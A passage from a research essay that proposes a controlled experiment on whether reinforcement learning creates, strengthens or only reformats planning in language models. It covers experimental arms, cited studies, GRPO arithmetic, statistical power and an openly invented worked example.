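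If arm D has only one answer per question, RL could therefore seem to add something that more text would also have added. D should have at least as many correct answers as B produced in training, and a second version of D could include the wrong ones too. Arm E should match D in the number and length of its answers. Otherwise, E − D will measure those differences as well as the effect of the teacher.

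### Parents trained from scratch

Even when pretraining data are public, no one can read trillions of tokens to find every example that might have taught a model to plan. Researchers can avoid this problem by pretraining a small model on data they have chosen.

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) did this in *Echo Chamber* with models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The pretraining data included up to three sets of worked solutions, each in a recognisable format. During RL, the models soon wrote almost all their answers in one format, and accuracy rose most during this change. The smaller models usually settled on short Python programs, while a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture settled on ordinary language. In one case, doubling the amount of one dataset in pretraining reversed the choice of format and lowered accuracy after RL.

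These models also improved on MATH-500 after RL on easier problems, in one case from 33.4% to 43.8%. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that RL improved the models' mathematics as well as their choice of format, although a better choice of format could also raise the score.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, provide stronger evidence that RL can build something new. They pretrained a small model on an artificial language in which rules replace strings of letters with single letters. They then used RL to train it to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens, with a reward that depended only on the format and the final letter. The harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time, so the model could solve them only with shortcuts, such as combining the rules "ae → c" and "bc → a" to rewrite "bae" directly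 as "a".

The pretraining data contained only single-rule steps. Before RL, the model failed all 1,024 attempts at each problem in the two hardest groups, but after RL it could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. RL reliably produced shortcuts only when the pretraining data contained runs of consecutive reductions. Data with a similar share of reductions but fewer such runs was not enough.

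Abdulsalam and colleagues also tested a close relative of arm D, in which the model repeatedly trained on its own correct answers. It improved faster than RL at first but then levelled off, and it used many invalid shortcuts. They explain the difference by the way GRPO uses wrong answers. Suppose n of G answers are correct, and some feature appears in k⁺ of the correct answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones. GRPO then changes the feature's probability roughly in proportion to

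k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

If four of 16 answers are correct, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of those four and in nine of the 12 wrong ones, the difference in its frequency is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the shortcut rarer. SFT on the correct answers would instead train the model to imitate the shortcut, which appears in half of them. A gap between B and D in planning could arise in the same way if answers written without a plan fail more often but sometimes succeed by luck.

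This study leaves the question about planning open. Compressing several steps into one shortcut is different from preparing for a later step, and Abdulsalam and colleagues analysed only what the model wrote. Their artificial language would suit a planning study because researchers know every valid step and could look in the activations for a later reduction before the model writes it.

### What to measure

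The main measure should be a causal test of both forward and backward planning. If the model is trained with RL on mathematics problems, testing it on couplets and the choice between "a" and "an" would show whether any effect on planning extends beyond mathematics. A test closer to the training domain would have the model choose "is" or "are" before a number it still has to calculate. Both kinds of test are needed, because RL could strengthen planning in mathematics without affecting rhyme.

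The test items should be new, because a memorised couplet has a predictable ending, and researchers could mistake a probe's success in predicting it for evidence of planning. The parent model should also get a fair prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who compared the baselines in several RL papers with official scores, argue that RL should at least outperform prompting with a few worked examples. Each model should process both its own text and text from the other arms.

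Testing outside the training domain does not remove the format problem. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, one model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. Random guessing would have done better, so the scoring program probably failed to find many of the model's answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of RL's gain outside its training domain comes from answer format.

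The arms will reach different accuracies and move different distances from the parent. Researchers should therefore save checkpoints throughout training and compare the arms in three ways:

- **At the end of training.** This gives the full effect of each kind of training.
- **At equal accuracy.** This checks whether one arm plans more only because it solves more problems. It can also hide a real effect, because if planning is what raised accuracy, matching on accuracy removes part of the difference. Arm C may never reach B's accuracy, in which case this comparison is impossible.
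- **At equal KL divergence from the parent.** This checks whether one arm simply changed more. All arms need the same text for this measurement, since Wu and colleagues found that RL produced less divergence on MATH-500 than on their generated problems.

The checkpoints would also show the order of the changes. In the models that Zhao and colleagues trained, the format settled within the first pass through the training questions. In the artificial language, shortcuts began to increase only around step 5,000 and overtook single-rule steps around step 12,500.

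### Why many prompts do not replace many runs

Repeating RL from the same checkpoint with different random seeds can produce very different models. In four runs by Mao and colleagues with correct rewards, all starting from 2.5% accuracy, final accuracy ranged from 61.5% to 90.5%. Testing one of these models on more questions would measure that model's accuracy more precisely, but would not show what RL usually does.

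If an arm has n training runs and each is tested on m items, the standard error of its average score is roughly

√(s_run²/n + s_item²/(n · m))

where s_run is the standard deviation between runs and s_item is the standard deviation between items. Suppose s_run is 4 points and s_item is 50, which is typical when each item is simply passed or failed:

| Training runs | Items per run | Standard error |
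|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.3 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 4.0 points |
| 8 | 125 | 2.1 points |
| 8 | 1,000 | 1.5 points |

Spreading 1,000 tests over eight runs is much more informative than doing 10,000 on one. The experiment also has to repeat every stage that involves chance. Each run of D should learn from a different run of B, and each run of G should start from a different run of F. Otherwise, one unusual teacher or chat model could affect all the results in an arm. Even then, the results come from one parent, and only repeating the experiment from another would show how far they generalise.

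### A worked example

In this invented example, M is the percentage of test items where changing the suspected plan changes both the later word and the words before it as expected. Each trained arm has eight runs.

| Arm | Invented average score |
|---|---|
| A, parent | 20 |
| B, RL with correct rewards | 38 |
| C, RL with shuffled rewards | 22 |
| C, RL with format-only rewards | 25 |
| D, SFT on B's correct answers | 32 |
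| E, SFT on the teacher's answers | 29 |
| F, chat tuning | 25 |
| G, chat tuning and then RL | 36 |

The effects are:

| Effect | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole RL run | 38 − 20 | 18 |
| Correctness, compared with shuffled rewards | 38 − 22 | 16 |
| Correctness, compared with format-only rewards | 38 − 25 | 13 |
| RL beyond its text | 38 − 32 | 6 |
| Teacher's text compared with B's | 29 − 32 | −3 |
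| Change in the effect of RL after chat tuning | (36 − 25) − (38 − 20) | −7 |

Most of the 18-point gain depends on rewarding correct answers. Learning from B's text alone gains 12 points, and RL adds another 6. These contrasts overlap, so the 16, 13 and 6 points should not be added together. With the standard errors from the previous example, a difference between two trained arms is uncertain by about 2 points. The 6-point effect is therefore probably real, while the −3 for the teacher's text could be due to chance. RL has a smaller effect after chat tuning, 11 points instead of 18.

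Someone who compared only the parent with arm G would find a difference of 16 points. This is close to the true effect of RL on this parent, but only by coincidence, because 5 of those points come from chat tuning. Someone who used the distilled arm E as the reasoning model would find a difference of 9 points and might attribute it to a reward that the model never received.

### What each hypothesis predicts

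| Measurement | RL creates plans | RL strengthens existing plans | RL changes only format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the suspected plan in the parent | No more effect than a random change | Works on some items | Works as well as after RL |
| B − C, format-only reward | Large | Positive | About zero |
| B's plan representation in the parent | No counterpart that affects the text | A counterpart with a weaker or rarer effect | A counterpart with the same effect |
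| Both models given the same text and a suitable prompt | Difference remains | Difference remains | Difference disappears |
| Checkpoints over time | No effect at first, then a rise | A rise from an existing level | An early change that follows the format |

A very weak plan in the parent model can look like no plan at all, so whether training appears to create plans or strengthen existing ones depends partly on how sensitive the test is. Researchers should decide before training how large an effect in the parent would count as an existing plan. They should also confirm that the test detects planning in a model already known to plan.

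Each hypothesis could be right for some starting checkpoints. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that RL produced new combinations of skills in a model that had learned each skill separately. The RL-trained model kept its lead over its starting checkpoint even at 512 attempts per problem. When SFT had already taught the combinations, the starting checkpoint caught up within 32 attempts, which suggests that RL had only made existing solutions more likely.

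The difficulty of the questions matters too. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that RL extends a model's abilities only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the questions are hard but within reach. If the RL questions are too easy or too hard, a null result is weak evidence that rewards cannot create plans.

The table leaves out one outcome, in which B and C plan more than A by the same amount. In that case, practice at continuing from its own text might have strengthened the model's planning, regardless of which answers earned the reward. That would count against Hanna and Ameisen's explanation, because mistakes do not lower the reward in arm C.

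### Cost and artificiality

With both versions of arm C and eight runs per trained arm, the full design needs 56 training runs, 32 of which involve RL. The Qwen team reported using 17,920 GPU hours for RL on its 8B model. At that rate, the RL runs alone would take about 573,000 GPU hours. But much shorter runs can still have large effects. Mao and colleagues trained a 7B model for 500 steps per run and repeated some conditions 32 times. Abdulsalam and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single machine with four H100 graphics cards.

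A second objection is that the experiment is artificial, since developers don't deploy models trained on shuffled rewards or invented languages. But the shuffled reward only has to help identify a cause, so it doesn't need to be useful in practice. The objection is stronger against small models trained from scratch, because their behaviour may not carry over to larger ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the preferred answer format differed between models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters.

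Researchers can reduce this concern by repeating the main result in an ordinary pretrained model. Abdulsalam and colleagues did so by training Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. After RL, the model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long to solve one step at a time, and every solution used at least one valid shortcut. In seven of nine test circuits, it also used a kind of shortcut that training had never required.

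The smallest version worth running has arms A, B, C and D, with shuffled rewards in C and eight runs of each trained arm, for a total of 24 runs, 16 of them with RL. The parent could be the last OLMo-2-7B checkpoint before mid-training, and the RL questions could be generated arithmetic problems. The reward should accept a correct answer in any layout, so that learning a particular format doesn't increase B's reward. Researchers could test for plans by replacing activations directly, without training a dictionary for every checkpoint.

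Before starting the runs, the researchers should check that the parent shows some planning on at least one of the tests, or that a short period of direct training can teach it to plan. If B then plans more than both C and D, they should add arms F and G next to test whether the effect survives chat tuning.
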